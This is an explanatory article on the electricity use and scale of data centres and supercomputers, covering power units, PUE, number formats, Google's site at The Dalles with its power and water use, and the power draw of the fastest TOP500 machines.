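# Energy Use and Scale of Large Supercomputers and Data Centres

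## What do the figures for power and computing measure?

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Web search, email, video, online banking and AI services all run in data centres. Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2024, they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Supercomputers, which scientists use for weather forecasts and physical simulations, are similar to data centres.

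The largest computing sites needed tens of megawatts in the mid-2000s and need more than a gigawatt in 2026. Companies publish few measurements of how much power their sites use, so most of the available figures are outsiders' estimates, and two figures for the same site often describe different quantities.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a million make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Electricity bills and national statistics report energy use, while cables, transformers and generators have power limits. Since a year has 8,760 hours, the 485 TWh that data centres used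 in 2025 correspond to an average draw of about 55 GW.

Capacity is the most power a site can draw. Average draw is lower because some machines stand idle, others are down for maintenance, and operators fill new halls with servers gradually. The research group Epoch AI puts the average for AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) uses 58% as its central assumption for 403 large American sites, and also tests values from 48% to 70%. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16 GW together, which gives an estimated 82 TWh a year in the central case. Varying only the assumed percentage gives a range of 68 to 99 TWh. None of these figures comes from metered electricity use.

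Some everyday comparisons help with scale:

- **One megawatt** is the average draw of roughly 830 American homes. The EIA's *Energy use in homes*, a page from the US government's energy statistics agency, gives 10,500 kWh a year for the average household, which works out at 1.2 kW.
- **One gigawatt** is about the output of one commercial nuclear reactor, according to the US Department of Energy's *How Much Power Does a Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (2018). It is also the average draw of Seattle, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates from the city's yearly consumption.

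Comparisons with wind turbines or households can mislead when they mix peaks with averages. The US Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* equates a gigawatt with 294 land-based wind turbines, which is true only while all of them run at full capacity. American turbines average about a third of their capacity over a year, so supplying a steady gigawatt would take about 900. Epoch AI equates a current AI rack of just over 100 kW with 100 American homes, while the IEA equates a much more powerful rack expected by 2027 with only 65 households. The IEA uses each household's peak demand, with everything switched on, which is several times the average.

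### From the substation to the chip

Transmission lines deliver electricity at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts, but a chip runs at about one volt. Transformers in the site's substation first lower the voltage, and smaller transformers near each building reduce it to a few hundred volts. Some sites also have their own power plants, known as on-site generation, which feed in at this stage.

The electricity next reaches the uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over within a fraction of a second if the incoming supply fails and holds the load until backup generators, usually diesel, have started. The electricity then goes to the racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall that hold the servers. Power supplies in the rack turn alternating current into direct current, and regulators beside each chip make the last step down in voltage. Each conversion loses a little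 energy as heat, so operators of AI sites are moving to high-voltage direct current inside the building. *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a survey for eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs border and police databases, describes an 800-volt design from the chip company Nvidia intended to minimise these losses.

Servers are the computers in a data centre. A conventional server relies on central processing units (CPUs), which handle varied tasks. An AI server adds accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. The IEA estimates that servers use around 60% of a modern data centre's electricity on average, storage systems about 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses about 7% at an efficient hyperscale site and over 30% at a less efficient company-owned one.

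AI equipment differs from other equipment mainly in how much power it draws per rack. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, asked operators for the most common rack power at their site. The average answer passed 11 kW for the first time, but a few very dense sites raised it, and without them it was 7.8 kW. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, draws over 100 kW. The power draw of AI work is also unsteady. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of a server's rated load within a second, and operators now use batteries to smooth these swings as well as to cover outages.

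### Where the heat goes

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In a conventional data centre, fans blow cool air through the racks and air conditioners remove the heat. Air can't carry heat away fast enough to cool a 100 kW rack, so modern AI sites use liquid. According to Epoch AI, a coolant usually flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which runs to cooling equipment outdoors.

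That equipment comes in two common forms. In an evaporative system, a chiller (in effect a large refrigerator) moves the heat into another water loop, which leads to a cooling tower. Some of the water evaporates in the tower, carrying the heat away. An air-cooled chiller instead blows outside air over its refrigerant coils, which loses far less water but tends to need more electricity. A site in a cool region can leave its chillers off for much of the year and use outdoor air instead.

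### IT power, facility power and PUE

IT power is the electrical power that the computing hardware needs: servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power is what the whole site needs, with cooling, conversion losses and lighting included. The ratio between them is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

facility power = IT power × PUE

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead, and a PUE of 2.0 means that each watt of computing requires another watt of overhead. News reports often give a site's IT power or its facility power without saying which, and the two can differ enough to cause confusion. For example, Epoch AI lists the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips for the AI developer OpenAI, at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power in March 2026.

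PUE can be an annual average or a peak value. The Green Grid, the industry body that introduced PUE, defines it in *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE)* as a ratio of energy, which operators normally average over a year. Engineers who size a grid connection need the ratio at the worst moment, on a hot day with every machine busy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls this peak PUE and assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Measured data in Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* show the seasonal effect. The company's sites together average 1.09 over a year, but its site in Storey County, Nevada, rose from 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.22 in the third. Operators across the industry report an average of 1.52, well below the level of the 2000s.

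PUE is a poor guide to how much useful work a site gets from its electricity. It includes the electricity used by idle servers as computing energy. It can also rise when a site becomes more efficient. If new servers do the same work with 80 MW instead of 100 MW, while overhead stays at 20 MW, total use falls by 20 MW but PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.25. PUE also excludes water use, so an operator can lower it by evaporating more water for cooling. Donnellan and colleagues recommend using PUE to follow one site over time or to study trends in large samples, and advise against using it to compare a few different sites.

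For example, a site with 100 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.2 needs 120 MW of facility power. If it draws 80% of that on average, or 96 MW, it uses about 841 GWh over the 8,760 hours in a year, as much as 80,000 average American homes. But 80% is at the top of Epoch AI's range. With the 58% that Guidi and colleagues assume, the same site uses about 610 GWh. Any estimate of yearly energy based on a site's capacity depends on this percentage, even when it isn't stated.

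Only part of the 100 MW reaches the GPUs. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's designs that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, and that all IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. At those ratios, the GPUs in the example get about 57 MW at full load, a little under half of the 120 MW. Processors get a much smaller share in an ordinary company data centre. In an illustration by eu-LISA, 60% of the electricity goes to IT equipment and about 30% of that goes to the processors, or about 18% of the total.

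### Operations per second and number formats

The computing work a job requires is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s), just as its power is the energy it uses per second. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸. Dividing speed by power gives performance per watt, which measures a chip's energy efficiency.

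A computing speed means little without the number format used. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow more precision. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number two or three, and an 8-bit number about one. Simulations of weather or nuclear reactions usually need 64 bits because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models can use less precise numbers because their output depends on the combined effect of billions of values, and small errors largely cancel. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data moved to and from memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia rates its H100, a GPU from 2022, at about 67 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit, which is about thirty times the 64-bit rate.

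An exaFLOP/s of scientific computing therefore takes a very different amount of hardware from an exaFLOP/s of AI computing. Even careful sources sometimes compare speeds measured in different number formats. Epoch AI credits the full Abilene site with more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The figure for Abilene is an 8-bit speed, while the figure for the GPT-4 machine matches the 16-bit rating of an older chip, the A100. The ratio is about 130 when both speeds are 16-bit.

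In its data sheets, Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", which apply only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. This doubles the quoted speed, but most AI work does not benefit from sparsity.

To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert each site's total speed into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit speed of all the chips, without sparsity, and divides by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A site with 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second counts as about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Power is not a reliable guide to this number. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which it runs for the AI developer Anthropic, has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but fewer H100-equivalents (818,000 against 1,019,000). Amazon fills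 its sites with chips of its own design, which deliver less computing per watt by this measure.

The H100-equivalent measures theoretical peak performance. It excludes memory, the links between chips, and speed in 4-bit formats, which are common when running finished models for users. Real computations reach only a fraction of the peak, called utilisation. Utilisation is separate from the load share in the worked example above, because a chip waiting for data can still draw a lot of power.

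### Supercomputers, hyperscale data centres and AI data centres

A supercomputer consists of many processors linked closely enough to work on one problem. In a weather model, for instance, each processor handles one patch of the atmosphere and must exchange values with its neighbours before any of them can start the next time step, so one late message holds up the whole machine. Builders therefore spend heavily on networks with very short delays, and researchers queue for a share of the machine.

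A hyperscale data centre is a very large site that an internet or cloud company, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta, builds to its own standard design. These sites have traditionally handled enormous numbers of small, mostly independent requests, such as web searches and database look-ups. If one server fails, software sends its requests to another. The network has to carry many separate streams of data cheaply, and a slight delay in one rarely disturbs the rest. There is no agreed minimum size. Guidi and colleagues require a capacity in the tens of megawatts but set no minimum floor area, because newer AI buildings have much more power capacity in the same space.

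Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 km, that share a hardware owner or an operator and run chips specialised for AI. Many belong to hyperscale companies, so the category overlaps with hyperscale data centres. AI data centres do two kinds of work, training and inference. A training run, which produces a model, resembles a supercomputer job because thousands of chips each process part of the data and must combine their results after every step. This requires very fast links within and between racks. Inference, the computation that answers a model's users, consists of separate requests, much like ordinary cloud work, although a large model may need several chips for each request.

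A large site does not necessarily work as one machine. The buildings may have no fast network between them, and an operator can divide the chips among several customers or run many jobs at once, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out. A site's total in H100-equivalents is therefore an upper limit on the hardware available to any single training run there.

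## How large was the Google site in Oregon reported in 2006, and what is there now?

The Dalles is a town of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River in Oregon, 80 miles east of Portland. Google opened its first self-built data centre there in 2006. The site became well known after Markoff and Hansell (2006) described it in The New York Times on 14 June that year. Later writers sometimes date their report to 2005. Figures for the site's size now span twenty years, and nearly all are estimates.

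### What the report described

Google was putting up two buildings, each the size of a football field, and two four-storey cooling plants, and had a permit for a third building. Markoff and Hansell expected the site to hold tens of thousands of cheap processors and disks, fastened with Velcro so that technicians could swap parts easily. Google kept the project secret. Local people knew it as Project 02, and the city attorney and city manager would not discuss it because they had signed confidentiality agreements.

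The Dalles was one part of a much larger network. Google had 8,000 computers in March 2001, according to a Microsoft researcher who had toured one of its centres, and 100,000 by 2003. The reporters' best guess for mid-2006 was more than 450,000 servers in at least 25 places, which implies that the network had doubled about every eleven months for five years. These numbers are rough, since the first comes from a competitor's employee and the last from outside observers. If each server drew 250 W, a plausible figure for a cheap machine of that period, 450,000 servers needed about 113 MW of IT power across all the sites.

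### Was it a supercomputer?

The International Herald Tribune published an early version of the report on 13 June under the title *Google's not-so-very-secret weapon*. According to that version, the new centre "may soon be one of the world's most powerful supercomputers". The phrase is missing from the New York Times text, which presents the site as an expansion of a worldwide network.

The later wording is more accurate. Google's servers mostly answered separate requests from millions of people, so they didn't need to be as closely linked as the processors in a supercomputer. Google spread its machines over many places to be near its users, because it had found that each extra millisecond of delay made people less satisfied. Some of its work, such as building the search index, did occupy many machines at once, but could be done with much slower links. The Dalles may have had about as many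 processors as a large supercomputer in 2006, but that alone doesn't show how fast they could have solved a single problem together.

Danny Hillis, a supercomputing pioneer, told the reporters that Google had built "the biggest computer in the world", but he meant the whole network. The Kurzweil Library's *Google's not-so-very-secret weapon* (2006), a summary on the website of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, blurs that distinction. It describes Google as already installing one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, omitting the original report's "may soon be". It also says Google planned to have 800,000 servers by 2011. In the original report, that number is Microsoft's most aggressive forecast for its own servers, of which it then had 200,000.

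### Why Google chose The Dalles

Cheap electricity was the main attraction. The dam beside the town can generate about 2,000 MW, according to *Place, People, Power and Responsibility* (Falkenberg, 2026), a presentation by an executive of the local utility, Northern Wasco County People's Utility District. In 2007 the utility charged its commercial and industrial customers an average of 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of 6.1 cents across Oregon. At that difference, a site drawing a steady 40 MW would save about $6.6 million a year.

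Aluminium smelters had come to the area for the same reason half a century earlier. One, across the street from Google's site, used 85 MW until it shut down in 2000, when energy prices soared. The region still had the power lines built for heavy industry after the industry had gone. It also had plenty of open land and surplus fibre-optic cable that telecommunications companies had laid during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

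*Keyword* (Strand, 2008), an annotated blueprint of the site in Harper's Magazine, reports that Google negotiated for a tax exemption, a fibre-optic ring built by the city and an assurance of cheap power from the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that sells the output of the Columbia's dams. The Bush administration had suggested privatising the agency, which would have raised its prices to market rates. Google bought the land in August 2005, four days after the president signed an energy law that left the agency unchanged. Google's conditions show how much the price of power mattered, though the timing doesn't prove that the law decided the purchase.

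Microsoft and Yahoo made the same choice and were building data centres about 130 miles to the north, around Wenatchee and Quincy in Washington State. By 2008 they had contracted for a combined 90 MW at Quincy. Barringer's *Thirsty for power and water, AI-crunching data centers sprout across the West* recounts that Microsoft wanted room to grow as well as cheap hydropower. The county around Quincy now has roughly 1,000 MW of data centre capacity, according to *A Closer Look* (2026), a survey by Columbia Riverkeeper, an environmental group that campaigns for a halt to new data centres. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory puts it at 750 MW. In March 2025 the county's utility limited the growth of data centre loads until it could finish new substations and lines.

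### The 103 MW estimate

Strand's blueprint showed three buildings of 68,680 square feet each. That agrees with the New York Times report, since an American football field with its end zones covers 57,600 square feet. To estimate the site's power, Strand multiplied the floor area by 500 W per square foot:

3 × 68,680 sq ft × 500 W = 103 MW

Google had built only two of the three buildings by then, as Strand mentions in the same article. The same sum for two buildings gives a third less:

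2 × 68,680 sq ft × 500 W = 69 MW

Even 69 MW is probably too high for the site as it stood in 2008. The 500 W figure was a projected industry standard for 2011, so the result was a forecast. The trade publication Data Center Knowledge also objected that Strand seemed to have applied this figure to the buildings' whole floor area, although only part of it holds computers. If computers filled half the floor, the result for two buildings would be 34 MW.

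It is also unclear whether the 500 W includes cooling. Strand puts cooling at half a watt for every watt of computing, a PUE of about 1.5. At that ratio, the 69 MW would include 46 MW of IT power if cooling is counted, and the whole facility would draw 103 MW if it isn't.

An estimate based on the number of machines is lower. Markoff and Hansell expected tens of thousands of processors. Even 100,000 servers at 250 W each would have needed only 25 MW, or about 38 MW with Strand's allowance for cooling.

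### What the electricity records show

Exact measurements of the site's electricity use exist. Falkenberg says the utility has billing-quality meters on the high-voltage circuits that serve its data centres. But Google keeps the readings private, so the best public evidence is the utility's total sales.

In 2007 the utility sold 391 GWh to all its commercial and industrial customers, an average of 45 MW. If Google bought its power from this utility, its average draw must have been below 45 MW, and probably well below, because the total includes every other business in the district. The site could have had a capacity of 69 MW only if its buildings were still far from full, which is possible a year after opening.

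The utility's sales to all customers have since nearly tripled, from 532 GWh in 2007 to 1,531 GWh in 2024, according to figures it supplied for the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *2024 Oregon Utility Statistics*. The increase of about 1,000 GWh a year averages 114 MW, more than the old smelter used. Households can account for little of it, since the town has gained only about 1,700 residents in 15 years. Most of the increase probably came after 2016. The utility's manager told Public Power Current, a trade news service, that revenue rose from $32 million that year to more than $120 million in 2024, although higher prices explain part of the rise.

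Data centres are the most likely cause, and Google is the only data centre company that Columbia Riverkeeper names in the county. But the statistics don't separate Google's share, so 114 MW is only an indication of its growth. It is consistent with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's June 2025 estimate of more than 135 MW of existing data centre capacity in the county.

### The AI buildings

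Google has since added two buildings. Columbia Community Connection's *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally* gives their floor areas as 288,000 and 290,000 square feet. Each is more than four times the size of a building on the 2008 blueprint.

Epoch AI's *Google The Dalles* (2026) estimates that the two buildings together have 154 MW of IT power, have the computing capacity of 202,000 H100s, and cost $5.8 billion. The first began operating around March 2025 and the second around April 2026. Each has about 77 MW, but the second seems to have more computing capacity, at 108,000 H100-equivalents compared with 94,000. They contain three generations of tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Epoch AI infers all this from satellite images, cooling equipment and the chips available at the time.

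County tax records offer a partial check on the cost. For the 2025 tax year, Wasco County assessed the property of Design LLC, the Google subsidiary that negotiated the expansion, at $2.3 billion and that of Google LLC at $1.1 billion. Only the first AI building, which Epoch AI estimates cost $2.9 billion, was running at that point. The amounts are of the same order of magnitude, though an assessed value can differ a good deal from what a company spent, and some of this property is older.

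The difference between the 154 MW and Strand's 103 MW does not measure the site's growth, because the two figures cover different buildings. Strand's covers the original three, one of which did not exist, and Epoch AI's leaves out everything built before the AI expansion. Epoch AI's figure also includes only IT power. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google, the new buildings need about 185 MW of facility power. The methods differ too, since Strand started from an assumed power per square foot and Epoch AI started from the cooling equipment.

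The new buildings give another reason to doubt the figure of 500 W per square foot. They are full of AI chips, yet their 154 MW spread over 578,000 square feet is about 266 W per square foot. Servers from 2006 are unlikely to have needed more power per square foot than AI hardware does now. At 266 W per square foot, the two original buildings would have had 37 MW of IT power.

Once the AI buildings are full, the whole site would average roughly 225–260 MW, several times its draw in 2007. This assumes that Google caused all of the increase in the utility's sales up to 2024, before either AI building opened, and that the full AI buildings draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, or 111–148 MW. The AI buildings alone have more IT power than Google's entire worldwide network had in 2006, according to the estimate above.

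The site may grow further. BPA's *Quenett Creek Substation* describes a new substation for a data centre expansion in the utility's area with an expected load of 300 MW. It doesn't name the customer, though Google is the obvious candidate. Google has also begun to seek electricity from sources other than the river. In *DCAC Presentation* (Zuckerman, 2026), a talk for the Oregon governor's advisory committee on data centres, the company reports a contract for more than 100 MW of wind power from a neighbouring county.

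### Water

Google's cooling towers at The Dalles evaporate water from the town's supply. Google used 12% of that supply in 2012 and about a third in 2024, according to Ehrlich's *As Google's water demands grow* (Oregon Public Broadcasting, 2026). The town used 1.3 billion gallons in 2024, so Google's share was about 430 million gallons (1.6 billion litres). In 2017 Google used 124 million gallons, according to ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply*.

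These figures also help check the estimate of electricity use. Evaporating a litre of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, and nearly all the electricity in a data centre becomes heat. If all the water Google used in 2024 had evaporated, it would have removed about 1,100 GWh of heat, close to the 1,000 GWh increase in the utility's sales. The match is partly luck, because cooling towers drain some of their water instead of evaporating it, and some heat escapes without evaporation. Still, two separate public records suggest electricity use of around 1,000 GWh a year before the AI buildings opened.

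The water figures became public only after a legal fight. The Oregonian asked for them in 2021, and Google argued they were a trade secret. The city sued the newspaper to keep them private, as the paper's reporter Mike Rogoway told the Columbia Journalism Review, and Google paid the city's legal fees. The city settled after 13 months and released the records. A Google manager later told Ehrlich that the company had wanted to protect the physical security of its sites.

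In 2021 Google also made an agreement with the city about the two new buildings. Google would pay $28.5 million for wells, storage tanks and pumps, and it transferred to the city the old smelter's right to pump up to 3.88 million gallons of groundwater a day. The city promised Google a certain amount of water each year and large tax reductions for 15 years. The pumping right doesn't guarantee that this much water is available. The smelter had drawn so much that the state listed the area as a critical groundwater area, and groundwater levels began to stabilise only after the smelter closed.

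The current dispute concerns the city's reservoir, on the edge of the Mount Hood National Forest. The city wants to raise the dam and enlarge the reservoir from 900 to about 3,000 acre-feet by about 2040, at a cost of about $70 million. The surrounding land belongs to the US Forest Service, which would have to study the environmental effects before issuing a permit. A bill in Congress, HR 655, would give the city 150 acres of this land, letting the city go ahead without the federal review.

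Environmental groups say the extra water is for Google. They fear for the Dog River, which provides almost 85% of the town's water and feeds a river system with threatened salmon and steelhead. The mayor, Richard Mays, says Google "is really not a factor in this at all" and that the city had planned the expansion anyway. Google says it is not behind the land transfer.

The city began work on a larger pipeline from the Dog River around 2012, well before its agreement with Google. In 2020, however, the Forest Service called a larger reservoir unforeseeable, after the city had said that its existing capacity met its needs. Google announced the two new buildings the next year. The city's 2024 water plan allowed for an unnamed "large industrial user" that needs about a million gallons a day, which is what Google uses. That is about 1,100 acre-feet a year, more than the present reservoir holds.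 It is hard to see how the city could have worked out its future needs without counting its largest user, though none of this shows that Google asked for the reservoir.

The House of Representatives passed HR 655 in December 2025. Hough (2026), a campaigner against the bill, writes in the post *Action Needed to Stop the HR 655 Mt. Hood Land Grab* that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who sits on the committee considering it, was noncommittal at first but said in August 2026 that he would oppose it. The bill had not become law by late September.

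## How much power do the fastest scientific supercomputers use?

The five fastest supercomputers on the public record draw between 16 and 42 MW each during a standard test. All five belong to public laboratories, which, unlike Google, publish how much power each machine draws. The figures come from TOP500, a project that has ranked supercomputers every June and November since 1993.

### From SAGE to LineShine

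Some large computers already needed megawatts of power in the 1950s. In 1958 the US Air Force began to operate SAGE, an air-defence network that grew to about two dozen command centres. Each centre had two identical IBM processors, one running and one on standby. *Engineers' Dreams* (Dyson, 2008) describes a centre with 58,000 vacuum tubes, 500 tons of air-conditioning equipment and a 3 MW power supply. The piece is a short story, but Dyson is a historian of computing and 3 MW is the usual figure in histories of SAGE. That figure is the capacity of the supply for both processors, so the average draw was probably lower.

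Fifty years later, a supercomputer used about as much power but did more than ten billion times as many operations per second. In June 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became the first machine on the list to pass one petaFLOP/s, eleven years after Intel's ASCI Red passed one teraFLOP/s, according to *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020). *Optimizing Communication by Compression for Multi-GPU Scalable Breadth-First Searches* (2017) puts the power of a 2008 petaFLOP/s machine at 3 MW. The next thousandfold increase took fourteen years, until Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed one exaFLOP/s in 2022.

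The table gives speeds in petaFLOP/s of 64-bit arithmetic. The last column gives performance per watt in gigaFLOP/s (billions of operations per second).

| Machine | Year of figure | Speed (petaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | GigaFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE centre, US | 1958 | about 75,000 instructions per second | 3 (supply) | – |
| Roadrunner, US | 2008 | 1 | about 3 | about 0.3 |
| Blue Gene/Q, US | 2012 | 16.3 | about 8 | 2 |
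| Fugaku, Japan | 2020 | 442 | 29.9 | 14.8 |
| Frontier, US (first exascale run) | 2022 | 1,102 | 21.1 | 52.2 |
| Aurora, US | 2024 | 1,012 | 38.7 | 26.2 |
| El Capitan, US | 2025 | 1,809 | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 2025 | 1,000 | 15.8 | 63.3 |
| LineShine, China | 2026 | 2,198 | 42.2 | 52.1 |

Most of the recent figures come from TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), and those for the Chinese machine LineShine come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Frontier has since improved to 1,353 petaFLOP/s at 24.6 MW. LineShine is about 2,000 times as fast as Roadrunner and uses about 14 times as much power.

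LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026. It is about a fifth faster and uses about 42% more power than the previous leader, El Capitan, which the US government uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. LineShine has no GPUs, probably because of US export controls, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026).

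Its processors are unusual CPUs, however. The machine has 45,360 processors with 304 cores each, or 13,789,440 cores in total. Its theoretical peak of 2,736 petaFLOP/s is about 60 trillion operations per second per processor, close to the 67 trillion of Nvidia's H100 in 64-bit arithmetic. Each core must perform 128 operations per clock cycle to reach that speed. Such wide arithmetic units help explain how a machine without GPUs comes close to Frontier's efficiency.

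### How the Linpack test works

TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on High Performance Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of simultaneous linear equations. The program fills a square table with random coefficients and eliminates one unknown after another, much as school pupils do with two or three equations. For n equations this takes about ⅔n³ operations, so:

speed = ⅔n³ ÷ running time

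The operator chooses n, the number of equations, usually making it as large as the memory allows because a larger problem keeps the processors busier. LineShine solved 37,647,359 equations, according to the list's data file (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). The coefficients alone, at eight bytes each, filled about 11 million gigabytes of memory. The solution took about 3.6 × 10²² operations, or about four and a half hours at LineShine's speed.

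Operators who report power give the average during the Linpack run. The rules let them meter part of the machine and scale up the result, except at the strictest of the three measurement levels, which requires them to meter the whole machine throughout the run. The reported figure excludes the building's cooling plant, so it is close to IT power. Facility power is higher. At a PUE of 1.1, for example, LineShine would need about 46 MW. Linpack keeps the processors busier than most scientific programs do, so a machine's average power over a year is normally lower than the reported figure. Reporting power is optional, and Microsoft gives no figure for Eagle, which ranks seventh.

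A second ranking, the Green500, orders the same machines by Linpack speed per watt. KAIROS, a small machine in Toulouse, led it in June 2026 with 73.28 gigaFLOP/s per watt. Its speed of 3.046 petaFLOP/s implies a power draw of 42 kW, a thousandth of LineShine's. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) explains that efficiency falls slightly as a system grows, which gives smaller machines an advantage. JUPITER Booster, which uses the same Nvidia chips and network technology as KAIROS, draws nearly 400 times the power but is only 14% less efficient.

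### What Linpack leaves out

Linpack performs many operations on each number it fetches from memory, which suits modern processors. Many simulations of fluids or structures perform only a few, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. A companion test called HPCG represents this kind of work. LineShine leads this test too, but its 22 petaFLOP/s is only 1% of its Linpack speed, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). El Capitan reaches 17.4 and Fugaku 16.0. El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack with almost the same power, but only 9% faster on HPCG, which suggests that five years of progress in arithmetic did little for programs that depend on memory.

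Linpack also doesn't measure speed in shorter number formats. Another test, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of the elimination with short numbers and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s on this test, 9.2 times its Linpack speed, while LineShine reaches only 3.6 times its Linpack speed and ranks fourth. El Capitan is therefore about twice as fast as LineShine at work that resembles AI, and it uses less power.

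This test has loopholes of its own. Supercomputing engineer Lockwood (2025) reports in *SC'25 recap* that a Japanese institute took both sixth and tenth place with one machine by running the test in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Lockwood also objects to the main list's ban on emulated 64-bit arithmetic. Emulation splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. It can be much faster than 64-bit circuits and equally accurate.

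### The 20 MW target

In 2008 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, published a study of what it would take to build an exaFLOP/s machine, with a goal of 20 MW. Reaching that speed with a thousand Roadrunners would have taken 3 GW, and *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) gives about the same figure for scaling up Jaguar, Oak Ridge's leading machine in 2009. DARPA's study allowed for better chips and projected 68 to 155 MW by 2015, at least three times the goal.

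In 2013 the US Department of Energy was aiming for an exascale machine that used 20 MW or less by 2022–2023, according to *Report of the Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Working Group on Distributed Computing* (2013). The limit had a financial basis. Electricity in the United States cost about $1 million a year for each megawatt, so a 20 MW machine would have an annual electricity bill of around $20 million.

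At 20 MW, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second can use 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each. Blue Gene/Q, an efficient design of the early 2010s, used about 500. *ENBB Processor* (2019) attributes 270 of those picojoules to the processor chips and the rest to memory, network and other parts. Arithmetic took only 3–6% of the total. Better arithmetic circuits alone therefore could not have brought the figure close to 20 picojoules, and designers had to reduce the energy used to move data and control the processors.

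GPUs provided much of the saving, because one GPU instruction directs many operations at once. Oak Ridge's first large machine with GPUs, Titan, needed 330 MW per exaFLOP/s in 2012. Its successor, Summit, needed 65 MW in 2018, and the next machine, Frontier, needs 19 MW. Summit reached the lower end of DARPA's projection three years late.

Some researchers remained pessimistic about power use until shortly before the first exascale machines. *On the impact of quantum computing technology on future developments* (2017) estimated that an exascale system built with the technology of the time would need more than a gigawatt. The estimate contradicts the paper's own example, China's Sunway TaihuLight, which was then the fastest machine and reached 93 petaFLOP/s with 15 MW. At that efficiency, an exascale system would need about 160 MW.

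Whether Frontier met the 20 MW target depends on whether the target applies to total power or to power per exaFLOP/s. Its first exascale run used 21.1 MW, slightly over the limit, but reached 1.102 exaFLOP/s, so it needed only 19.1 MW per exaFLOP/s. El Capitan and LineShine also stay within 20 MW per exaFLOP/s but use far more than 20 MW in total. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, uses almost twice the target power per exaFLOP/s. In 2025, JUPITER Booster became the first machine on the list to deliver a full exaFLOP/s using less than 20 MW in total.

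### Why public machines stay in the tens of megawatts

Money is the main limit on how much power a scientific supercomputer can use. At $1 million per megawatt-year, electricity for a 1 GW machine would cost $1 billion a year. The Department of Energy's entire deal with the chip company AMD for two new supercomputers is worth the same amount, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Google's two AI buildings at The Dalles cost nearly six times as much. A company can hope to recover such a sum from customers, but a laboratory has to fit the machine and its electricity into a public budget.

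Actual electricity bills are harder to establish. *Energy Concerns with HPC Systems and Applications* (2023) calculates that Frontier's electricity would cost $3,165 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or nearly $28 million over a year of continuous running. It also puts Fugaku's 2020 bill at nearly $60 million. That works out to about 23 cents per kilowatt-hour even if Fugaku had drawn its full Linpack power all year, so the bill probably covered more than the computer itself, or the figure is too high.

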